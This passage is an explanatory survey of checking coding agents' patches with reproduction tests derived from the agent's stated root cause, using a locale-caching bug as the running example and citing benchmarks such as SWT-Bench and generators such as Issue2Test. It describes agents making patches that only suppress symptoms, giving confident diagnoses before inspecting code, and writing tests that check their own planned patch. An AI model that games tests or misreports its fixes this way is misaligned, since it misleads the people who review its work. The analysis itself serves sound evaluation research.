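# Reproduction tests derived from an agent's diagnosis as a check on its patch

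## Causes, symptoms, patches and tests: what the check is

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software on request. Given a description of a problem and access to the code, it returns an edit. Along the way, it usually writes down a cause for the problem. Reading this explanation isn't enough for a reviewer to tell whether the cause is real or whether the edit addresses it. One way to check is to turn the explanation into a test, a short program that should fail on the old code, where the alleged cause is still present, and pass once the edit has removed it.

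### A bug, a report and a unit test

Suppose a web application shows the same reports to users in several languages. Its function `format_date(date, locale)` turns a date into text. The locale is a code for the reader's language and regional conventions, such as "fr" or "en". Formatting takes time, so the programmer added a cache, which stores earlier results for reuse.

```python
cache = {}

def format_date(date, locale):
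    if date not in cache:
        cache[date] = write_out(date, locale)
    return cache[date]
```

The function caches each result under the date alone. When a French user opens a report page, it stores "14 mars 2026" for that date. When an English user opens the same page an hour later, the function finds the entry for 14 March and returns the French text. The English user files a bug report saying that the dates on the report page are in French, although the account language is English. A bug report, also called an issue, describes what somebody saw. This one doesn't mention the cache or the French user's visit that triggered the problem, because the person who wrote it knew about neither.

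The programmer did have a unit test for the function. A unit test calls one small piece of code with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one:

```python
def test_english_date():
    assert format_date(date(2026, 1, 5), "en") == "5 January 2026"
```

The line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. The oracle is whatever decides the expected result, which here is the programmer's knowledge of how English speakers write dates. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists other oracles that repair researchers rely on, including a reference implementation and the judgement of a human reviewer. The oracle is right in this case, but a set of tests only samples what a program does. This test passes on the broken function because no earlier call has stored 5 January in French.

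### How an agent gets from an issue to a patch

A patch specifies the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) describes the task as taking an issue and a code repository, the project's whole collection of files, and producing a patch that resolves the issue. In some systems, human designers set the order of the steps beforehand, while in agents in the strict sense, the model picks each action after seeing what the last one did.

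*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of an agent's run. The agent notes that the issue mentions a bug in `misc.py` and opens the file. It then writes that the comparison operator is wrong, edits the file, runs the tests and submits its patch. The log of thoughts, actions and observations is the run's trajectory. Real trajectories are much longer. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 400 trajectories from four openly downloadable models working on real repository tasks, which averaged 70 steps.

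A root-cause claim, or diagnosis, is the agent's statement of which fault in the code produces the reported behaviour, and how. "The comparison operator is wrong" is a diagnosis that leaves out the how. A fuller diagnosis also gives the mechanism, the chain from a triggering input through a faulty state to the visible failure. For the date bug, the correct diagnosis is that the cache key (the label under which the function stores a result) omits the locale. When someone formats a date in one locale, the function caches the text under a key that matches requests for that date in every locale, so the next person to request the same date in another locale gets the wrong text.

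Agents get diagnoses wrong fairly often. Wang and colleagues used a language model to split the reasoning in their trajectories into 76,537 single claims about the task and the code, and an automated checker then compared each claim with the original repository and the documentation. Diagnoses belong to the type of claim that locates where the existing code falls short. Such claims made up only 2.3 percent of the total, but the checker rejected at least a tenth of them for every model. The researchers re-checked a sample of its rejections by hand, across all types of claim, and upheld 86.3 percent. They also traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches back to false claims about the task or the code. But a false claim doesn't by itself mean the patch is wrong, since 96.7 percent of the successful runs contained false claims too. Often the agent had corrected itself later, or the patch didn't depend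 on the mistake.

One of their trajectories, on a task from the open-source music server Navidrome, resembles the date bug. In the first of 63 steps, before running any commands, the model Qwen3.6 wrote that it would add a parameter to a cache key "to prevent cache collisions". The sentence closely followed the task description, which required the new parameter in the key. An agent can therefore give a specific-sounding explanation early in a run without having inspected any code.

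### Three patches for the date bug

Suppose the agent edits the report page to empty the cache before each rendering. The English user now gets English dates and closes the complaint. But `format_date` still caches its results by date alone. If a nightly job e-mails a French customer and then an English one about the same invoice, the English customer still reads "14 mars 2026". This edit is a symptom patch, which removes the reported behaviour in the reported situation but leaves the fault in place.

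The agent could instead change the key from `date` to `(date, locale)`. French and English text then have separate entries, and the function returns the right one wherever the call comes from. Most programmers would probably write this fix.

Another programmer might decide that the cache was never worth the trouble and delete it, so that the function formats every date from scratch. That patch is also correct, because the function can no longer return a wrongly stored result. It makes the function somewhat slower, but the user hadn't complained about speed. The two correct patches share almost no code, and a fair test has to accept both.

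The programmer's existing unit test is no help in choosing. It passes with all three patches, as it did on the original code.

### When passing the tests was enough

The first tools that repaired programs automatically judged patches only by whether they passed the tests. GenProg, which searched through random edits by a kind of artificial evolution, accepted a patch once the program passed every available test, and so did the related tools RSRepair and AE. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers before 2015 seldom measured whether patches were correct. They counted patches that passed, which the field now calls "plausible". In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-ran the published patches and found that only 110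 of GenProg's 414 gave correct outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed. Many of the test scripts had checked only whether the program exited without an error code, and ignored its output. The team then examined the plausible patches. GenProg had a correct patch for 2 of 105 defects, against the 55 its developers had reported; AE had 3 of 105 and RSRepair 2 of 24. Of the 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. In the image library libtiff, for instance, a faulty check for integer overflow was firing when it shouldn't, and the patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, which can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects, at least as many as any of the other three tools. When they gave GenProg corrected scripts and stronger tests, it produced no patches.

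The other 2015 audit used a second set of tests to judge patches. For *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues gathered 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment text and one that came mostly from a test-generation program run on a model solution. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) built patches using the instructor's suite, and the researchers judged the patches with the generated suite. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75 percent of the generated ones. Patches did worse when the suites were swapped. In one case, a student's function for the median of three numbers failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. A GenProg patch made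 the function return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The patched function passed all six generated tests, but it gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, an input the student's own version had handled correctly. This is called test overfitting, where a patch passes the tests used to build or select it but fails others that a correct patch would pass. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and Wu and colleagues report the same problem in present-day agents. These were tiny programs by novices, so the 75 percent is not an estimate for commercial software, but the design can be used elsewhere because it separates the tests used to build a patch from the tests used to judge it.

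### The check

A coding agent produces a written diagnosis, which GenProg never did, and a person or a model can write a test from it. This is a kind of reproduction test, a test written to fail because of a reported bug and to pass once the bug is fixed. According to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), tests that trigger the bug are often missing when it is reported, so agents have to create them during the repair. Agents with a fixed workflow often have a step for this, while freer ones may submit a patch without ever trying to reproduce the problem.

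For the date bug the check goes like this:

1. Take the root-cause claim: the cache key omits the locale.
2. Work out what must happen if the claim is true, and write a test from it. If the key omits the locale, then formatting a date in French and afterwards in English will give French text twice. The test makes those two calls and requires English text from the second.
3. Run the test on the original code and see it fail, in the way the claim predicts.
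4. Apply the agent's patch.
5. Run the same test again and see it pass.

```python
def test_same_date_in_two_locales():
    d = date(2026, 3, 14)
    assert format_date(d, "fr") == "14 mars 2026"
    assert format_date(d, "en") == "14 March 2026"
```

On the original code, the first assertion passes and the second fails because the second call returns "14 mars 2026". Both pass if the locale is added to the cache key or the cache is removed. The test still fails with the symptom patch, which clears the cache when a report page loads. The test calls `format_date` directly without loading a report page, so the cache isn't cleared between the two calls.

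The test should be run on the original code too, a step that is easy to skip. The programmer's old test would pass after any of the three patches, but it also passed before them, so its result doesn't show what the patch did.

A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes on the patched code, so whether a test qualifies depends on the patch. Benchmarks, the collections of past issues on which researchers compare agents, include the developer's own fix for each issue as a reference patch, and SWT-Bench, for example, scores reproduction tests against it. Benchmarks also have official tests, which the agent can't see. *SWE-Touch* (2026) follows the usual rule that an agent has resolved an issue when the official tests that used to fail now pass and those that used to pass still do. A team with a fresh bug report has neither a reference patch nor official tests, so in steps 4 and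 5 "fail-to-pass" refers to the agent's patch, which may be wrong.

When the test passes, people may draw any of three conclusions. The weakest is that the behaviour changed, and two calls that used to return French text twice now return French and then English. A stronger one is that the patch removed the mechanism, so that no sequence of calls from anywhere can return text stored for another locale. The third is that the diagnosis was true, meaning that the missing locale in the key put French dates on the English user's screen. All three happen to hold for the date bug and the corrected key, which makes them easy to mistake for a single finding.

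## How tests that reproduce a reported bug are generated and scored

Most research on reproduction tests is about issue-derived tests, which a person or a model writes from the bug report alone. The scoring rules from this research also apply to tests derived from an agent's diagnosis, and most of the ways a generated test can go wrong are common to both kinds.

### SWT-Bench

Later researchers have mostly used or copied the benchmark from *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024). It takes its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from 12 popular Python projects. SWE-bench uses the developers' tests to score a patch written by an agent, while SWT-Bench uses the developers' patch to score a test written by the system.

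SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks selected from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Each task comes from a pull request that the project accepted, that resolved an issue and that included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of these tasks, mainly because the developers' own tests didn't pass reliably on the reference patch, and kept 1,983. To save money, they ran their experiments on a subset of 276 called SWT-Bench Lite.

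For each task, the system gets the text of the issue, which averages 318 words, and the original code, which averages more than 1,500 files. It gets neither the reference patch nor the developers' tests. The scoring program then runs the generated test twice. Let R be the original code, X the reference patch, and R ∘ X the code after the patch. A run ends in F (fail) or P (pass), and a test t reproduces the issue if

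```
exec(t, R) = F   and   exec(t, R ∘ X) = P
```

In the paper's example, the function `isValid` should accept only letters and digits but also accepts a name with a line break at the end. A test that requires `isValid("name\n")` to be false fails on R and passes on R ∘ X. A test that requires `isValid("name")` to be true passes on both versions because it doesn't trigger the bug. A test that requires `isValid("name")` to be false fails on both because its expectation is wrong.

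Systems often write several tests at once. The set succeeds if at least one test fails on R and all of them pass on R ∘ X, so a set with a good test can still fail because of a bad one. Crashes count as failures, so a test with a misspelt variable name fails on R just as a good test does, and only the run on R ∘ X shows that it is broken.

The second measure, change coverage, is the share of the reference patch's lines that the generated tests run:

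```
ΔC = (removed lines that T runs + added lines that T runs)
     / (all removed lines + all added lines)
```

T is the set of generated tests. The scoring program checks whether T runs the removed lines in R and the added lines in R ∘ X. A modified line counts once as removed and once as added. T "runs" a line if adding T to the project's existing tests makes the line execute more often. Lines that can't execute, such as documentation, don't count. Coverage doesn't measure whether a test catches the bug. A test like the programmer's old unit test for `format_date` would run every line that the corrected cache key changes and achieve 100 percent coverage, but still miss the bug.

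The original results are now mainly of historical interest. With a single prompt, GPT-4 succeeded on 3.6 percent of the 276 tasks, partly because fewer than half of its answers were well-formed patch files. A more forgiving file format raised this to 9.4 percent. The team also tried agents built for repair, changing little in their instructions except "solve the issue" to "create unit tests that cover the issue". The best of these, SWE-agent, reached 15.9 percent, or 18.5 percent when instructed to run its tests before submitting them. That version of SWE-agent wrote a test that failed on the original code for 46.4 percent of the tasks, but for only 19.2 percent did it write one that also passed once the reference patch was applied.

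SWE-agent wrote successful tests for 44 issues and correct patches for 50, but only 7 issues were in both groups, about as many as chance would produce. Apparently, the agent was no more likely to reproduce a bug if it could fix it. When GPT-4 was given a proposed patch and the files it changed before writing the test, its success rate on 172 tasks rose from 8.1 to 10.5 percent. The rise was the same whether or not the patch was correct.

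### Filtering patches with generated tests

Mündler and colleagues then tried using the tests to filter patches. SWE-agent wrote both the patches and the tests. The researchers kept a patch only if it passed every generated test, including any that had not failed on the original code. The paper's conclusion describes a stricter rule, under which a test that failed on the original code must pass on the patched code. The filter did not use the reference patch.

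Of the patches that survived the filter, 47.8 percent were correct, more than twice the agent's precision without the filter. The filter's recall was 20 percent, meaning that it kept one in five of the agent's correct patches and discarded the rest.

The low recall is unsurprising, since SWE-agent's tests succeeded on fewer than a fifth of the issues and a broken test rejects good patches along with bad ones. The precision is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on a pass, because more than half of the patches that passed every test the agent wrote were wrong.

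Better tests keep more of the correct patches. In *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) filtered the patches of five high-ranking repair systems with tests from their own generator. For the top system, precision rose from 74.2 to 78.8 percent, and the filter kept 72.6 percent of the correct patches, a much better recall than 20 percent. But these figures imply that, out of every 100 patches, the filter removed about 20 correct ones and 11 wrong ones. When most of an agent's patches are already right, rejecting patches automatically can do more harm than good, even with a fairly good test. A failed test may still be a useful reason for a person to look at the patch again.

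### Later benchmarks and current success rates

*TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) has 449 Python issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human experts had checked for clear descriptions and suitable tests. It is named after test-driven development, the practice of writing the test before the code. It leaves out tasks whose developer tests weren't fail-to-pass or covered none of the changed code. It defines success as SWT-Bench does, but runs only the tests that a system added or changed, while SWT-Bench runs the whole files that contain them. This difference seems to matter little in practice. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier version of their generator scored 37.0 percent on both TDD-Bench Verified and the subset based on SWE-bench Verified that Mündler and colleagues later added to SWT-Bench.

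Python is a favourable case, though. *MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,963 tasks from 51 projects in Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. These came from 2,132 repair tasks, after the removal of 169 on which the developers' tests gave unreliable results. Its results, reported in September 2026, cover 12 combinations of agent and model on a subset of 340 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding on 65.3 percent, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra reached 56.5 percent. All 12 combinations did better on Python than they did overall. Claude Code with Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5 percent of the Python tasks, against 52.5 percent for C++. The percentages imply that the subset had only 40 Python tasks, of which Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 33.

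The choice of agent also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 11.8 percent of the tasks in one agent and 55.3 percent in another. Stray tests still lowered scores. Claude Code with Opus 5 wrote at least one fail-to-pass test for 79.4 percent of the tasks, but its success rate was about 14 points lower because other tests in the same set failed on the reference patch.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Language | Highest success rate found | Reported |
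|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench Lite | 276 | Python | 52.5% | April 2026 |
| TDD-Bench Verified | 449 | Python | 63.0% | April 2026 |
| TDD-Bench-Java | 250 | Java | 46.4% | May 2026 |
| Multi-SWT-Bench Lite | 340 | eight languages | 65.3% | September 2026 |

The first two rates come from Ahmed and colleagues, and the Java rate from Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*. The rows aren't a ranking, since the models and tasks differ. Java also complicates scoring because code must compile before it runs, and a test that refers to a function missing from the original code won't compile. Ahmed and Shinnar count this as a failure on the original code.

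Any of these rates may overstate performance on new bugs, because models may have seen public issues and their fixes in training. Ahmed and colleagues tested for this with 267 issues from 2025, all newer than the training data of the model they used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their generator's rate was 42.7 percent, compared with 63.0 percent on TDD-Bench Verified. The newer issues also came from less popular projects, which may have worse bug reports, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

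### Four ways to write a test without the fix

No reference patch is available during generation, so a generator can run a test on the original code but has to predict how the test will behave once the bug is fixed. The four generators below differ mostly in what they base that prediction on.

*Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022) introduced LIBRO for Java. LIBRO prompts a model for many tests from the same bug report (50 in the original version), applies rule-based corrections and ranks the results. In the Python version that Mündler and colleagues built, it draws five tests and runs each on the original code to see whether it fails. The model then makes a rough judgment of whether each error matches the problem in the issue, and LIBRO picks the shortest test from the preferred group. On 750 bugs from Defects4J, an older Java collection, LIBRO produced a reproducing test for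 251 but ranked one first for only 149. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) found that the ranking rules worked in the same way across 15 models.

Issue2Test puts more work into each test. Nashid, Pradel and colleagues (2025), in *Issue2Test*, have the model first list possible root causes, project conventions and relevant files. Each possible cause goes into its own test prompt. The program runs the resulting test on the original code and then chooses among these steps:

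1. If the test passes, the model rewrites it so that it fails because of the issue.
2. If the test doesn't compile or crashes for an unrelated reason, the model repairs it, with help from a search for missing imports.
3. If an assertion fails, the model judges whether the issue explains the failure. If it decides that it doesn't, it revises the assertion.
4. If the model accepts the failure as the reported one, the test becomes a candidate.

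The loop runs for at most 20 rounds, then the model ranks the candidates and submits one. On an issue in the web framework Django, the first draft failed because it hadn't registered its example data class with an application. The model fixed this, and the next run ended in a failed assertion, which the model accepted as the reported bug. The finished test failed without the reference patch and passed with it.

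With the small model GPT-4o-mini, Issue2Test reproduced 84 of the 276 issues in SWT-Bench Lite (30.4 percent) at a median cost of about five cents. Its weak point is step 4, where the model judges a failure but cannot confirm its judgment. In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the model attributed a failed assertion to the missing feature in the issue, but the test still failed after the reference patch (fail-to-fail). The same thing happened in 3 of the 11 Sphinx tasks.

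AssertFlip, which Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan published in 2025, begins with a test that passes on the broken code. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, describe the order of work: the model plans a test, writes a passing version, inverts the assertion and then criticises the result. For the date bug, the passing version might look like this:

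```python
def test_same_date_in_two_locales():
    d = date(2026, 3, 14)
    format_date(d, "fr")
    assert format_date(d, "en") == "14 mars 2026"
```

This version records the bug as if it were correct behaviour. Inverting `==` to `!=` gives a test that fails on the original code. Because the earlier version passed, its imports, setup and calls must work, so the new failure can only come from the assertion. AssertFlip rules out most accidental failures this way before it submits a test. These steps don't establish whether the recorded behaviour is the bug from the report, or what the correct output should be, so the inverted test above would accept an empty string as the English date. Ahmed and colleagues list AssertFlip with GPT-4o at 36.0 percent on SWT-Bench Lite.

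The test generator e-Otter++ uses trial patches in place of the missing fix. It begins with ten prompts for the same issue. Five show or hide different parts of the context, and five rewrite the report, for example by simplifying it or removing its code. Removing code can help. A report about the mathematics library SymPy included a snippet that used NumPy, another library, which wasn't installed in the test environment, so a model that copied the snippet wrote a test that couldn't run.

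The program runs each of the ten tests on the original code. A critic model uses the log to check whether the test fails for the right reason. If it doesn't, the model gets extra code and tries again, up to ten times. A separate repair program supplies five candidate patches. The generator keeps the tests that fail on the original code and pass on at least one of these patches, giving priority to tests that failed at an assertion over tests that crashed. It then picks the remaining test that runs the most changed lines.

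The trial patches improved the selection more than anything else. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TDD-Bench Verified, they raised the share of issues for which the chosen test was fail-to-pass against the reference patch from 47.4 to 63.0 percent. At least one of the ten tests was fail-to-pass for 71.7 percent of the issues. The critic was less reliable. When GPT-4o judged tests from an earlier version of the generator, 49 of the 176 it approved weren't fail-to-pass. It also rejected 128 of 449 tests that the developers had written.

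A trial patch can be wrong, and a test may pass on it because both contain the same mistake. Ahmed and colleagues suggest getting the trial patches from a different system than the final patch, which costs more. They estimate that the whole procedure with Claude already costs $2.75 per issue, compared with five cents for Issue2Test.

### Why generated tests fail

Filippelli and colleagues studied the failures of AssertFlip and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, on SWT-Bench Verified. They ran each tool with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The four combinations produced 994 tests, of which 435 failed the benchmark's scoring. Two of the researchers labelled each failure independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.953, where 1 is perfect).

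| Class | Main causes, with counts | Failing tests | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure | test environment 120; wrong use of a library 101; output format 26 | 258 | 59.3% |
| Misimplementation | steps that don't trigger the bug 65; wrong assertion 58; wrong input 35 | 158 | 36.3% |
| Misunderstood requirement | edge case 13; meaning of the description 6 | 19 | 4.4% |

The shares are calculated from the paper's counts. In the paper's text, the first two classes together make up 30.0 percent of all generated tests, but by its counts they make up 416 of 994, or 41.9 percent.

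Misunderstandings of the bug cause more failures than it first appears, because they also make up much of the middle class. A test whose steps have nothing to do with the bug's trigger usually comes from a wrong idea of the bug, as does a test that checks the wrong thing. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the test accepted only an empty list, although a list of valid file formats was also correct. Adding these two causes to the misunderstood requirements gives 142 failures, about a third of the total. Some mechanical failures could arguably be added too. When a model assumed that a SymPy method could never return "unknown", the researchers counted it as wrong use of a library, but it is also a mistake about what the code should do.

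The mix of failures depends heavily on the tool and the model. OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini accounts for 81 of the 120 environment errors, and 180 of its 196 tests failed. With GPT-5-mini, 45 of AssertFlip's 263 tests failed, only 20 of them for mechanical reasons. AssertFlip also wrote far fewer tests than OpenHands with the same model (263 against 464), so part of its lower failure rate comes from tasks for which it produced no test. Still, stronger models and a check that the test runs seem to remove mechanical failures first, so mistakes about the bug make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

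The researchers also added a one-sentence hint to the issue in 11 failed tasks and used AssertFlip with GPT-5-mini to generate new tests, seven of which succeeded. The hints fixed all three tests with wrong assertions and both with wrong inputs, but only two of the six with library mistakes. The result is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the hints after learning why each test had failed, and someone with a new bug report wouldn't know which hint to give.

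### What the score leaves out

A test scores a point if it fails on the original code R and passes on R ∘ X, the same code with patch X applied. This shows only that the test can distinguish those two versions. It doesn't show whether the test would pass or fail with a different patch, and an agent's patch nearly always differs from X.

Suppose the reference patch fixes the date bug by adding the locale to the cache key. One test opens the report page in French and then in English, and requires English dates the second time. It fails on the original code and passes on the reference patch, so it counts as reproducing the bug. It would also pass on the symptom patch that empties the cache whenever the page loads, so an agent that edits until this test passes could stop at that partial fix. Another test checks that the cache has an entry keyed by both date and locale. It also counts as reproducing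 the bug, but it would fail on the correct patch that removes the cache.

The test from the previous section, with its two direct calls to `format_date`, gives the right result for all three patches and gets the same score. To distinguish between these tests, a benchmark would have to run them against many correct and incorrect patches.

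## Writing the test from the agent's stated root cause

A diagnosis such as "the cache key omits the locale" describes the inside of a program, but a test can only run the program under chosen conditions and compare what happens with an expected result. To write the test, somebody has to work out what the program would do if the diagnosis is correct, then decide where to observe it.

### What the diagnosis predicts

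It helps to split the diagnosis into four parts. For the date bug they are:

- Trigger: someone views a date in French, and someone else views the same date in English before the program restarts.
- Faulty state: the cache holds French text under a key that consists of the date alone.
- Path to the failure: the later call finds the date in the cache, skips the formatting and returns the stored text to the page.
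- Visible result: the English user reads "14 mars 2026".

The agent's one-line diagnosis explains only the faulty state. Whoever writes the test has to get everything else it needs from the code or the agent.

Together, the parts predict behavior that isn't in the bug report. If the English user comes first, the French user should get English dates. If nobody has viewed a date since the restart, an English user should get the correct text. Predictions about when the bug should not appear help separate rival explanations. If the report page passed the wrong locale to `format_date`, as another agent might claim, the English user would get French text even as the first visitor.

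Some diagnoses are too vague to predict anything. "Locale handling is broken" fits almost any wrong date, so almost any failing test would seem to confirm it. A workable rule is to reject a diagnosis until someone can name one input that should go wrong and a similar input that should go right. "The comparison operator is wrong" doesn't meet this standard, but it is easy to complete. If the code has `<` where it needs `<=`, equal values should go wrong and unequal values shouldn't. In the Navidrome run, Qwen3.6 wrote that its new parameter would prevent cache collisions but didn't say which two requests collide.

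A real diagnosis can be specific enough to split into a trigger, a faulty state, a visible result and the path between them. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) introduces iCAT-agent, a repair system that explores the code first when an issue is vague. For an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, it started from little more than the name of a component and produced a summary that pointed to lines 795 to 806 of one file, where a loop switches off a flag called `show_offset` whenever the labels on an axis stand for years or months. It also identified the text behind this flag as the only place where the year appears on an axis with monthly labels. The trigger is a plot with monthly labels, the faulty state is the flag, the visible result is a missing year, and the path between them is the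 code that builds the text.

### Where to look

A test can observe the program where the user interacts with it, near the suspected fault, or somewhere in between. Bug reports often don't give enough information to choose. Chen and colleagues found that 35.2 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified name neither the buggy file nor the buggy function. The share was 41.2 percent in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 tasks in several languages. Someone with only such a report can do little more than write a test that repeats what the user did.

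For the date bug, the user's entry point is the report page. A test that fails there shows that the diagnosed fault leads to the behaviour in the complaint. But the page runs a lot of other code, so the test may fail for unrelated reasons, and an edit to the page can make it pass while `format_date` stays broken.

Calling `format_date` directly removes most of this noise and covers every caller at once. But the test may then fail for a reason unrelated to the complaint, because the function can be wrong in a way that the page never triggers. So it makes sense to write one test for the page and another for the function.

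The test could also read the cache itself, which is the most direct view of the faulty state. This is useful for investigating a failure, but asserting on the cache's contents is a bad idea because its layout is the programmer's choice, and a correct patch may change the layout or remove the cache.

### Where the expected value comes from

The expected value should come from the requirement. The English user should see "14 March 2026" because that is how the application writes dates in English, as it did before anyone considered a patch. If an agent runs its planned patch and copies the output into the test, it has only recorded what the patch does.

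Chen and colleagues describe a SWE-agent run on a task from the web framework Django. The agent's patch wrongly removed an optimisation that used BETWEEN, a keyword for ranges in database queries. The agent's test then checked the query's text for the pattern the patch had introduced, when it should have checked the rows the query returned. A test like this can pass even when users get the wrong data.

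Sometimes the requirement doesn't specify the exact value to expect. For example, the application might have no rule on whether English dates begin with the day or the month. The diagnosis can still suggest a weaker requirement, here that the English text mustn't depend on who visited before. A test could format the date in English with an empty cache, empty the cache again, format the date in French and then in English, and require the two English results to match. This test would pass if both dates were wrong in the same way, so an exact value is better where one exists.

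### Five tests for the date bug

The five tests below concern the same complaint, and each starts with an empty cache. `render_report(report, user)` builds the page and calls `format_date(report.date, user.locale)` to format the report's date, which is 14 March 2026.

```python
def test_a_page_in_two_languages():
    render_report(report, french_user)
    page = render_report(report, english_user)
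    assert "14 March 2026" in page

def test_b_function_in_two_locales():
    d = date(2026, 3, 14)
    format_date(d, "fr")
    assert format_date(d, "en") == "14 March 2026"

def test_c_key_has_date_and_locale():
    d = date(2026, 3, 14)
    format_date(d, "en")
    assert (d, "en") in cache

def test_d_page_clears_cache():
    cache["marker"] = "old text"
    render_report(report, english_user)
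    assert "marker" not in cache

def test_e_page_passes_english(monkeypatch):
    seen = []
    def record(d, locale):
        seen.append(locale)
        return ""
    monkeypatch.setattr(reports, "format_date", record)
    render_report(report, english_user)
    assert seen == ["en"]
```

Test B is a shorter version of the test from the first section. Test E temporarily replaces `format_date` with a stand-in that records the locale the page passes to it.

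| Test | Underlying claim | What the test encodes | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The key omits the locale | The trigger and the visible result | Report page |
| B | The key omits the locale | The trigger and the wrong text that the function returns | `format_date` |
| C | The key omits the locale | The faulty state, described through one planned fix | Cache |
| D | Old text is still in the cache when the page opens | The planned symptom patch | Cache |
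| E | The page passes the wrong locale (false) | The faulty state of this rival claim | Call from the page to `format_date` |

The first line of Test A comes from the diagnosis, even though the whole test looks as if it could have come from the bug report. A test based on the report alone would probably render the page once for an English user and expect English text, and it would pass on the broken code.

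Tests C and D show how easily a test can end up checking for a planned edit. The diagnosis is that entries for different locales get mixed up, and nothing in it requires a key made of a date and a locale. Test D has even less to do with the diagnosis, since nobody complained that the cache was full and a page isn't generally required to empty it.

### Checking why the test failed

The next step is to run each test on the original code. Test E already passes there, which counts against the rival diagnosis. If a test fails, it should fail in the way the diagnosis predicts. For test B, the log should show that the function returned "14 mars 2026" when the test expected "14 March 2026". Test B also fails if the machine has no French language data and the first call crashes, but that failure has nothing to do with the cache.

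It can help to run test B again on the original code with the French call removed. The test should now pass, because the trigger is gone. If it still fails, something other than the stated mechanism is enough to cause the failure.

Automated systems mostly use cruder checks. Agentless, a repair system with a fixed order of steps, uses reproduction scripts that print "Issue reproduced" when they detect the buggy behaviour and "Issue resolved" when they detect the fix, according to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*. A script that crashes because of a misspelt name would print neither, so the messages are more informative than a bare failure. But the model also writes the conditions for printing each message, so a script based on a misunderstanding of the bug will print the wrong one.

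iCAT-agent has a similar weakness. Its test-writing agent treats the bug as reproduced once at least one test fails on the original code. Chen and colleagues write that this filters out invalid expectations, but a test with a wrong expectation fails on the original code too. In one task, from the project Flipt, a test had overwritten a whole configuration object and lost a default value. The agent recognised the mistake only after several patches in a row had failed the test.

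For crashes, a program can compare a reproduction test's failure with the original incident. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a debugger that a running program calls when it catches an exception. The debugger sends the call stack and its local variables to a coding agent. The default prompt instructs the agent to examine this evidence before forming a root-cause hypothesis, then find or write a minimal reproduction that fails before the patch and passes after it. The failing run should produce the same type of exception as the incident, with the same location at the top of the call stack. If the agent can't reproduce the problem, it has to report its change as unverified.

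This would rule out many accidental failures, such as a missing import in the test. But the requirement is only in the prompt, and the software doesn't enforce it. Zhang and Jiang tested that the prompt contains the requirement, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the model obeys it or whether a reproduction is adequate. The debugger also truncates each captured variable to 200 characters, so the agent may lack the data it needs to reproduce the incident.

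The comparison has limits even when the agent follows it exactly. Two faults can cause the same exception on the same line, for example when two callers both pass a missing value to a function. The date bug causes no exception because the function just returns the wrong text, so the only error in test B comes from the test's own assertion. That error would have the same type and location if the function had returned an empty string.

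Wrong results therefore have to be judged by their content, and several systems leave this to a model. In *Echo* (2026), a model compares the failure in the log with the issue description and is instructed not to accept a failure alone as sufficient evidence. If the model approves the test, a program that uses no model runs it on the original code and on code with trial patches, much as e-Otter++ does. The program searches the logs for words such as "pass" and "ok" to see whether the test changed from failing to passing. After two unsuccessful retries, the system returns its last test anyway, so its output can include tests that never passed these checks. The model's approval isn't strong evidence if the model is no more reliable than the critic model in e-Otter++.

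*Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) reports more encouraging results for tests that do change from failing to passing. Its generator combines a language model with Pynguin, a tool that searches for useful sequences of calls without reading the issue. A Pynguin test could change from failing to passing through a mere side effect, so the researchers examined all of those tests by hand. They also examined 50 of the model's tests, and all 50 dealt with the core of the issue. But these tests had already been selected because they failed without the accompanying patch and passed with it. A new bug report has no trusted patch with which to select tests this way.

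### Diagnoses that guide the patch

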